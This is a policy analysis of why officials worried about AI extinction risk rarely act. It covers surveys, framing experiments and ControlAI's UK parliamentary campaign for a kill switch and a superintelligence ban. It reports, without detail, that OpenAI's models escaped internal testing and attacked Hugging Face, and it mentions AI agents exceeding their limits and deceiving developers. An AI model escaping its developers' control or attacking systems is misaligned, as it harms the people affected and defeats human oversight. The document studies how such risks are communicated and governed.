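Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report how each respondent's risk estimate relates to their choice between safety and speed. But 87% of respondents put the chance of losing control at 10% or higher, and only 32% favored safety over speed. If all the respondents answered both questions, at least 55% must have given such an estimate without favoring safety.

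The gap is smaller than it looks, because a "balanced" approach could include mandatory testing, which would be stricter than current federal law, and because most of these respondents thought that losing control of AI would probably not kill millions of people.

The totals are much less informative about the 34 respondents who put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. About 35 respondents favored safety, but without the individual answers there is no way to tell whether they were almost all the same people, whose policy views would then fit their fears, or an entirely separate group.

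Amram counted 42 senators who take catastrophic risk seriously, yet Congress has passed no law restraining advanced AI. The lack of a law doesn't show a gap between any senator's concern and what that senator proposes, because a senator can't pass a law alone and some of the 42 may support strong bills that never reach a vote.

### Explanations that concern beliefs

The gap has six plausible explanations, which the surveys help to separate into political constraints and officials' own beliefs. IST's respondents answered a confidential questionnaire, so they could favor safety without floor time, a committee's permission or their party's approval. If they still did not favor it, their beliefs are a more likely reason than those constraints.

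One possible explanation is that people respond to whether a danger seems real but hardly distinguish a 1% chance from a 20% chance. The 24% who were too uncertain to name an acceptable risk fit this explanation, although refusing to put a number on mass death can also be a considered moral position.

Another possibility is that officials sincerely believe racing is safer, which would make their support for speed consistent with their fears. Some IST respondents stressed winning the competition with China in their written comments, while others wanted to put resources into arms control. The congressional review found a preoccupation with China in both parties, but a member who often mentions China may be thinking of jobs or weapons and have no view on which country would build a safer superintelligence.

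These two explanations are hard to tell apart. IST has invited researchers to analyze its data, and they could start by checking whether people who gave higher risk estimates were more likely to favor safety. If they weren't, insensitivity would be one explanation. But in the decision model, a higher risk also doesn't change the choice of a rational official who is sure that China will race. Researchers would therefore also have to ask each person how likely China is to slow down if America does, and none of these surveys reports answers to that question.

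There is more direct evidence of low efficacy. Many IST respondents wrote that the government has no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign, and some complained that it cannot test AI systems without relying on the companies that sell them. In the survey's cybersecurity section, 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits, and another 48% said it would depend entirely on how people had set up the system.

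But the same people thought testing would work well. They were more doubtful that the government could carry it out. That doubt is a reason to hire testers and build laboratories, and an official who shares it might support a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's. Doubts about international coordination are more likely to push people toward racing, because they make a rival's restraint seem unachievable.

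### Explanations that concern institutions

Worried legislators could still fail to act because they lack time, fear losing support in their party, or don't sit on the relevant committee. None of the surveys measures these obstacles directly, so the evidence comes from what Congress did in 2026.

Congress had little time in September to pass AI legislation. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but expected the process to be slow. Congressional leaders control the schedule, though. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, and the House left anyway, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. More time would not have settled what to pass, because lawmakers agreed on little, as Nix (2026) reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI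 Is Dividing Washington* nine days after McDaniel.

Party pressure discourages legislators from departing from their party's position or helping the other side. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans in local government expected similar harms from AI but wanted different policies. Party pressure would produce this pattern, but so would sincere disagreement about the role of government, and a survey of opinions alone can't distinguish between them.

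Working with the other party can hurt Democrats politically too. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules. A leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft. The critics may have been protecting their party's advantage before an election, or they may have thought the draft was too weak. Pressure would be easier to distinguish from conviction if Congress voted on laws by secret ballot, but it doesn't.

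The evidence on committee jurisdiction is even weaker. Some House members privately resisted Lieu's select committee because it might take work from their own committees. This shows that jurisdiction matters when Congress creates a new body, but not that it has stopped any particular safety bill. Britain's government has a similar problem. Teneo found that responsibility for AI was divided among the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the technology department.

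Members' personal investments may also help explain why Congress has not passed a law limiting AI development, since such a law could lose them money. The news outlet Sludge found that 105 members of Congress, about one in five, have household investments in AI companies or in the businesses that supply their infrastructure, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026). But the other four in five have no such investments, and that majority has not passed a law either. A fair test would take members who express the same fears and compare how those with and without investments vote on the same bill, but Congress has not yet held a recorded vote on any of the main proposals for restraint.

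## What experiments show about wording

An advocate who wants a legislator to act on extinction risk can choose whether to talk about extinction, jobs, children or competition with China. Researchers call this choice framing, and they test its effects by giving people different messages at random and comparing the responses. Most of these experiments have tested members of the public. The one large experiment on legislators used emails about competition and ethics, not extinction.

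### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, a think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, randomly assigned each office one of six versions, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for a control group, only basic background on the think tank. The frame was either technological competition or AI's ethical effects. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar.

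Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the stories and fact sheets, as well as webinar registrations and attendance. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control email, and expert information by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information. The researchers consider the two equally effective.

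Framing AI around its ethical effects or around competition also made no clear difference to legislators' interest, whichever party they belonged to. An advocate may therefore not need to present AI as a contest with China to get their attention. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

Clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill. A legislator who reads about a wrongful arrest may want to regulate facial recognition or may only be curious, and in many offices an aide probably did the clicking. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can even undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. The AI emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, when the subject was newer and fewer legislators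 had a position to defend.

### What makes people more worried

Tests on the public have dealt with extinction directly, but they separately measure how worried people are, whether they would do anything about it, and whether they support a law. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

Concern seems the easiest to change. Hoes and Gilardi raised it with a few headlines, and Kestin and Soares found that it rose during their Harvard event. Participants at the event chose from seven ranges, and 61% of the 89 chose the same range both times. The mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, but this overstates the change because the middle answer moved up by only one range.

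People who completed surveys before and after Soares's talk also became surer of their answers. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and the share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction rose from 73% to 85%. But Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they knew what Soares hoped to hear. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room did not complete both surveys, and those who didn't may have found the talk less convincing.

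People who knew only a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for those who knew a great deal. Many officials are also new to the subject, so their first briefing might affect them more than later ones. But a busy legislator might spend ten minutes on the subject rather than an evening.

The kind of story also affects how concerned people become. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about AI harms. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics. This puts extinction warnings at a disadvantage, because the danger is to everyone and there is no identifiable victim yet.

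### What makes people willing to act

People who worry about AI don't necessarily act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling.

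Jobs came first and children second. Extinction came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method shows which messages people prefer to others, but not how much effect any of them has. Everybody saw messages on several themes, so there was no control group. Extinction messages could rank last and still make people more willing to act than no message would. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. Better-written messages about extinction might do better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than its presentation.

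Their focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme. People cared deeply about losing their jobs but seldom connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026. This preregistered, randomized trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about AI harms. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

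Extinction was the weakest theme in both tests, but the most effective theme differed. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include environmental harms, and jobs did much better in their American sample than in the British one. The most effective message in one country could therefore be a poor choice for advocates in the other.

According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the British researchers also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harms did most to make people willing to act. This may be because people can oppose a data center at a local meeting, while few know how to oppose a weapons program.

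Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Their test did not distinguish between these explanations. The first does not fit their ranking well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death but did better than those about extinction.

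*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample to the third explanation. They agree that the film influenced public opinion, even though no one had lived through a full nuclear war either. They reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in World War II. On this view, warnings about AI might become more persuasive after an incident that people could picture.

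Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in AI risks, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They are advocates, but people worried about extinction would not obviously want the result they found. The team hopes that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They have not tested whether it would, and this is doubtful. A parent who worries about chatbots might be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

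Both tests also came before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation made extinction risk national news in the United States, so the ranking might be different now.

### Fear and the belief that something will work

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the best-known theory of frightening messages, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In the model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is and whether it could affect them. If the danger seems slight, they ignore the warning. If it frightens them, their response depends on efficacy, which means whether they think the recommended action would work and that they could take it. If they do, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it.

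If the theory holds in Congress, a senator who fears superintelligence but can't think of a workable law might find it more comfortable to decide that the scientists are exaggerating.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reports an experiment from a master's dissertation at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

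The frightening article raised readers' perception of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. But readers found this article less credible than the hopeful one, which partly offset the effect of fear.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among people who had read the hopeful article, although the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The hopeful article seems to have raised support partly by making readers more confident that regulation would be effective. Feeling hopeful did not cause the increase, since people who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation.

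The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. This may be because their hope came from believing that existing efforts would succeed, which made a pause seem less necessary. An advocate who reassures officials that good rules can control the danger may therefore gain votes for testing but lose votes for a pause.

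These results support half of Witte's theory. Believing that regulation would work made people more willing to support it, as the theory predicts. But the frightening article did not backfire, even though it offered no solutions. This may be because the survey question described a new agency, which gave frightened readers something to support. A 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals in general, led by the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum, had similar results. The appeals worked better when they included a message about efficacy, but there was no good evidence that they backfired without one.

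Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have caused the results. A grant program that funds work on existential risk helped pay for the study.

The evidence about efficacy is better in climate policy. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Telling them about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022, hardly changed their belief that government responds to citizens. A short fictional film about the activism behind such a law changed that belief much more. The film also increased donations to lobbying organizations by 19% and searches for information about climate marches by 54%. But it also stirred emotions, so the change in belief may not fully explain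 these increases.

Social Change Lab's trial fits Witte's model less well, because the model is about fear and anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act. People usually get angry at someone they hold responsible, such as a company that wants to build a data center nearby. In many extinction warnings, the danger comes from a future machine, which is harder to be angry at. Coxon's accusation that two named companies were "gambling with our lives" might work differently from a forecast, though nobody has tested this.

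Efficacy also means something different for officials than for citizens, who need to believe that a phone call to Congress matters. A senator needs to believe that a bill could pass, that companies would obey it and perhaps that China would not take advantage. None of these experiments changed beliefs of that kind.

### Support for particular rules

People can support a rule without accepting the warning behind it. The opinion research firm Engagious found this in focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened to it. The script proposed six measures, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a kill switch and stronger export controls on chips. Participants in the first round supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe (Engagious, *Topline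 AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

This result is useful to sponsors of testing and kill-switch bills, who may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. It is less useful to advocates of a ban on superintelligence, because the main reason for a ban is a danger that most people have to believe in before they will accept the ban's drawbacks. Johanna's results on the pause fit this, since fear mattered more for the stronger measure.

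In the first round, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed speculative to them now seemed plausible.

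We can't be sure that the Hugging Face story made the difference, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. It held separate focus groups instead of randomly assigning people to versions, and it reports no sample sizes or scores. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people respond better to events than to forecasts.

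Conservatives in the focus groups were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that the government would enforce them competently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Both groups had doubts about whether regulation would work, but a script that promised tougher enforcement to reassure the liberals might put off the conservatives.

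Larger surveys find that concern and support for regulation go together. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, found more support among people who thought AI was risky and among those who knew more about it. It also included a conjoint experiment, in which people judge sets of rules whose features vary at random. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred to give authority to government rather than to AI companies. The experiment varied the rules, not the warnings, so the link between perceived risk and support could have other causes. For instance, people who already favor regulation may be more willing to believe that AI is dangerous.

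### Does mentioning China reduce support for regulation?

Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers drop their support for regulation when he mentions China. A good test of this claim would randomly tell some people about competition with China and then ask everyone whether they support a particular AI law. None of the available studies does all of this.

America's New Majority Project, a polling project associated with the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked Americans what kind of AI policy they wanted, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then repeated the question. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points, a large change, but only to 33%. Some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what answer the pollster was looking for. We don't know how many,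 because there was no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most American voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Everybody got the same question, so this poll can't show whether mentioning China lowered support. It does suggest that the race argument fails to persuade most voters when a pollster also presents the case for safety. The first poll presented China's lead as a threat, while the second presented it as a downside of something people wanted.

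A 2018 survey experiment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, did vary the message. It gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy tradeoffs. The experiment concerned rivalry between the two countries, not domestic rules for AI companies, and it took place long before most people had used a chatbot.

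The Engagious focus groups suggest that advocates could answer the race argument by proposing a binding international agreement. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, but most of them supported such an agreement. They objected to one-sided limits, as Mark Beall and Ro Khanna do. In the New Majority poll, though, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement, so advocates would probably also have to explain how inspectors could check compliance.

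### Do officials respond like the public?

Officials have more political experience than most citizens, get advice from staff and lobbyists, and have to think about their party and the next election. Any of these could make them respond differently to a message. Political scientists have often tested the same treatment, such as a differently worded argument, on both ordinary people and elites, including current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers.

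In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how elites and the public responded to 162 experimental treatments. The two groups responded significantly differently to only 19 of them, or about 12%. If this holds for AI, tests on the public are a reasonable guide to how officials will respond.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this reassuring result has a serious weakness, because most of the treatments had hardly affected anyone. If a message changes nobody's mind, the two groups have responded in the same way, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to a message that does work. When Guntermann and Lenz looked only at treatments that had a clear effect, the share with a significant difference between the groups rose sharply.

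| Treatments included | Number | Elites and the public responded differently |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| After removing unsuitable cases and combining similar ones | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Only those that clearly affected the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Only those that clearly affected elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the differences. When researchers select cases in which one group responded strongly, they include some flukes that the other group is unlikely to share. The numbers are also small. But extinction messages clearly affect the public's level of concern, so these rows may be more relevant to these messages than Kertzer's overall 12%.

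Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of elites and the public. The two groups' opinions were much more alike once he adjusted for differences such as age and education, which suggests that those differences explain much of the gap. To predict how a member of Congress will respond, researchers might do better to study older, highly educated members of the public than the public as a whole.

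One experiment found a difference between MPs and the public on a subject close to loss of control. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked members of the UK Parliament and the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Some read that Russia had threatened to use nuclear weapons through an automated launch system, and others that humans would control the launch. Members of the public rated an accidental nuclear attack as more likely with the automated system, but MPs did not rate it as significantly more likely.

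The MPs may have trusted military systems more, or may have thought human control was just as prone to accidents. The experiment may also have included too few MPs to detect a modest effect, since politicians are much harder to recruit than members of the public. Advocates should not assume that a scenario about machines acting by themselves will frighten legislators just because it frightens voters.

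The public tests also measure responses that advocates don't need from officials, such as willingness to sign a petition, which Trippenbach and colleagues studied. Legislators are already paid to attend to public dangers, including wars and pandemics that most voters rarely think about, and they can act without joining a mass movement. Extinction could therefore be a good subject for a private briefing even if it is a poor one for a petition. But it could also work badly in briefings if legislators think that talking about it would make them look foolish to voters.

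Schiff and Schiff's method could help settle this. Researchers could send legislative offices emails that support the same bill but focus on extinction, cyberattacks, children or competition with China, and record who cosponsors it. They would probably need to include many state legislatures to get enough cosponsors for a clear result, but they could measure whether officials back a bill, not only whether they open an email.

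## Who delivers the warning, and the campaign in the UK Parliament

García Martínez briefs politicians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Members of the UK House of Commons usually have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, often have fewer, and some have none.

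Politicians in this position can't work out for themselves whether an AI system might deceive its developers, so they have to judge the person who tells them. An expert could plausibly know. A speaker with nothing to sell has less reason to exaggerate, and one who gives up money to speak, as Jacob Coxon did with his Anthropic equity, is probably sincere. Legislators are less likely to suspect that someone from their own party or church is an opponent with a hidden purpose. They also have reason to listen to constituents, who may know little about AI but whose votes they need.

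Few people have all these qualities, since those who know the strongest models best usually work for the companies that sell them.

ControlAI's advisers try to win politicians' trust by citing people with more credibility than they have. García Martínez thinks politicians won't believe an adviser who simply announces that AI could kill everyone, so she shows them the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and its list of signatories, and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. If a politician objects that chief executives are only hyping their products, she points to Hinton's resignation from Google and to employees who gave up equity. She also brings newspaper articles and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

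### Messenger experiments

The messenger effect is the difference it makes who delivers the same message. It was close to zero in an American experiment on AI's environmental effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 people to five groups. Four groups read a short text from a scientist or a journalist about either how AI saves energy or how much it consumes. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table gives each text's effect compared with reading nothing.

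| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the messenger moved the ratings by two points at most, compared with about 50 for changing the content. The messenger made a significant difference to only one outcome in the study, people's preference for an AI-enabled refrigerator, and with so many outcomes tested, that result could easily be due to chance.

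But the two messengers were very similar. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists' authority, and neither speaker had an obvious financial interest. We therefore can't infer from the experiment whether a legislator would respond differently to a chief executive than to an employee who had resigned. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from company heads worked better on liberals than on conservatives, which suggests that some differences between messengers matter.

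Climate communication researchers have done more to test whether it helps when a speaker shares the audience's party or faith. In a 2021 field experiment, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues showed Republicans in two congressional districts online videos about climate change. The speakers included a former Republican congressman and an evangelical climate scientist. Viewers' acceptance of climate science rose by several percentage points, but the team did not test the same videos with less sympathetic speakers, so the content rather than the speakers may explain the rise.

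An advocate can also cite scientists as a group. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI. According to the gateway belief model behind the experiments, people who learn that experts agree change their own beliefs and then become more willing to support action.

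These experiments concerned AI's benefits. It would be hard to use the same method honestly for extinction, because AI researchers disagree widely about that risk. An advocate can truthfully say that many leading scientists take the risk seriously, but a legislator who hears this as a consensus may feel misled after meeting a skeptical scientist.

ControlAI's campaign involved legislators, unlike these experiments, so it is more direct evidence of how politicians respond when somebody warns them about extinction in person. However, it had no control group.

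### A statement with "extinction" in it

ControlAI began asking UK politicians to sign a statement in September 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings between then and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. Members of the Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the sample, members of the Lords (peers) 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

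The statement's signers note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They praise specialized AI for its benefits to science and medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They urge the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

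When ControlAI first showed this text to several MPs and staffers, they all predicted that "nobody will add their name" to a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but she kept the word because leading scientists described the danger that way, and she did not think a few early opinions justified changing a central part of the message.

The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, because no colleagues had signed yet. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as ControlAI held more briefings. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and meetings became easier to arrange. The total passed 100 around December 2025 and reached 125 by May 5, 2026, 93 in the UK Parliament and 32 in the other legislatures.

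If this account is right, the politicians who signed early were important messengers for those who signed later. They had no special knowledge of AI, but they had shown that a politician could sign without embarrassment. García Martínez also mentions the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress as outside causes, and either could have made MPs more receptive without encouragement from colleagues.

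She describes the message as spreading "faster and faster" by early 2026. That may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament, but the rate of new signatures did not keep rising. ControlAI gained about 100 in its first 15 months, or nearly seven a month, and then about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125". ControlAI had begun pressing for a ban by then, so its staff may have spent less time collecting signatures.

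### What the 48.5% measures

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. In a later evaluation, lgonza and a co-writer put the rate at 48.5%, counting only politicians who had a meeting and had not backed the campaign beforehand. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings they report, about 78 politicians signed after a meeting, and the other 47 or so must have signed in some other way, such as by email.

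Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They declare this conflict of interest and say that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They also got their figures from ControlAI.

Even if every figure is correct, the rate doesn't mean that half of Parliament would sign after a briefing. ControlAI wrote to politicians widely and followed up persistently, but those who spent 45 minutes hearing about AI risk were probably more interested or worried than those who ignored the emails. The 93 signatories in the UK Parliament are split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. A fairer test would be to invite a randomly chosen group of politicians first, then compare everyone in that group, including those who never replied, with everyone not yet invited.

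Signing also commits a politician to less than the word "extinction" suggests. The statement's first sentence accurately reports what other people have said, and the government had already promised binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign out of loyalty to that promise while thinking extinction very unlikely.

The statement is broad enough that its supporters can also call for more AI development. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and one of the campaign's most prominent supporters, told Ahmed that the companies were racing toward a technology they admit could threaten humanity's existence. She also said Britain was "being left behind" in AI development, and her definition of success included serious investment in British AI as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. These aims are compatible if Britain invests in systems that fall well short of superintelligence,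 but a minister could meet half of her request by building more AI.

### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-writer compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it was among the fastest and most efficient they found. The table gives their figures for ControlAI and three of the others, with two rates calculated from them. Zero Hour promotes a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask sought a climate change law.

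| Campaign | Supporters | Of whom MPs | Time | Parliamentary staff | MPs gained per month | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | About 46 | 16 months | About 3 | 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 192 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 3 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 7 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 10 | 6–12 |

ControlAI looks less exceptional when we count only MPs, who have far more power over legislation than peers or members of the other legislatures. It gained MPs' support about as fast as Zero Hour did, and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge did. Its efficiency is also within Zero Hour's range. The evaluation counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI began asking for support in September 2024. Counting from September would lengthen the period to about 20 months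 and lower both ControlAI's speed and its efficiency.

The evaluators reasonably reply that most MPs already had opinions about climate change and Europe, while few had heard of superintelligence, and that ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. The Big Ask's supporters signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that takes an MP almost no effort to sign. The evaluators also compared ControlAI with successful campaigns, which is a harder test than comparing it with typical ones. ControlAI's results are therefore impressive for such a new subject, but it has not yet had a success comparable to those of the Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, or the People's Pledge, which contributed to a referendum.

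### From signatures to a kill switch

The campaign's supporters brought the subject to Parliament. In January 2026, peers raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one specifically about an international moratorium, and questioned ministers about a ban. Such debates put ministers' answers on the record but do not oblige ministers to act.

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that he had drafted with ControlAI's help. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) had 11 co-sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent. It would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down a data center, or the AI systems in it, during an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to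 believe that an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Data center operators could then have asked the High Court for relief.

The amendment does not mention extinction, but it would require the government to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". An emergency qualifies only if the AI system that causes it is already available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An escape from internal testing, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, might therefore not qualify.

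MPs debated NC12 alongside many other proposals on June 16, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments they voted on, which do not include NC12. The Commons then passed the bill and sent it to the Lords. Sobel later urged peers, in an article for PoliticsHome, to take up his kill switch in the autumn. Peers were proposing amendments for the bill's committee stage by August 21, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The government was still promising to pass the bill on November 30, so the kill switch is not law.

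### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel went further on September 8, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drafted the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the technologies that lead to it, and create criminal offenses punishable by large fines or prison. The government would also have to seek a global ban.

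According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. This definition reflects the fear of losing control more closely than the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which depends on how well a system performs tasks. But a regulator would have to judge whether a system could defeat the government before it had tried to.

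Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek an international agreement.

This letter is stronger evidence of support for restraint than the campaign statement, because its signers asked for a ban. Coxon's resignation probably helped, since he had posted about it on the day Sobel introduced the bill and it was being widely reported when the letter appeared. His post can't have prompted the bill, because ControlAI had already written it.

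*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the ban but was considering narrower measures on national security. Without government support, such a bill has very little chance of becoming law. Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, for Friday, November 13. Bills like his must wait behind higher-priority bills, and most are never debated.

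### What the government says

British ministers have taken the danger seriously for some time without accepting the campaign's remedy. Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but pointed to the rules that already applied to AI. Two months later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer, said most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That works for a hiring tool or a medical device, but regulation at that stage would come too late for a system that escaped its developer's control before release.

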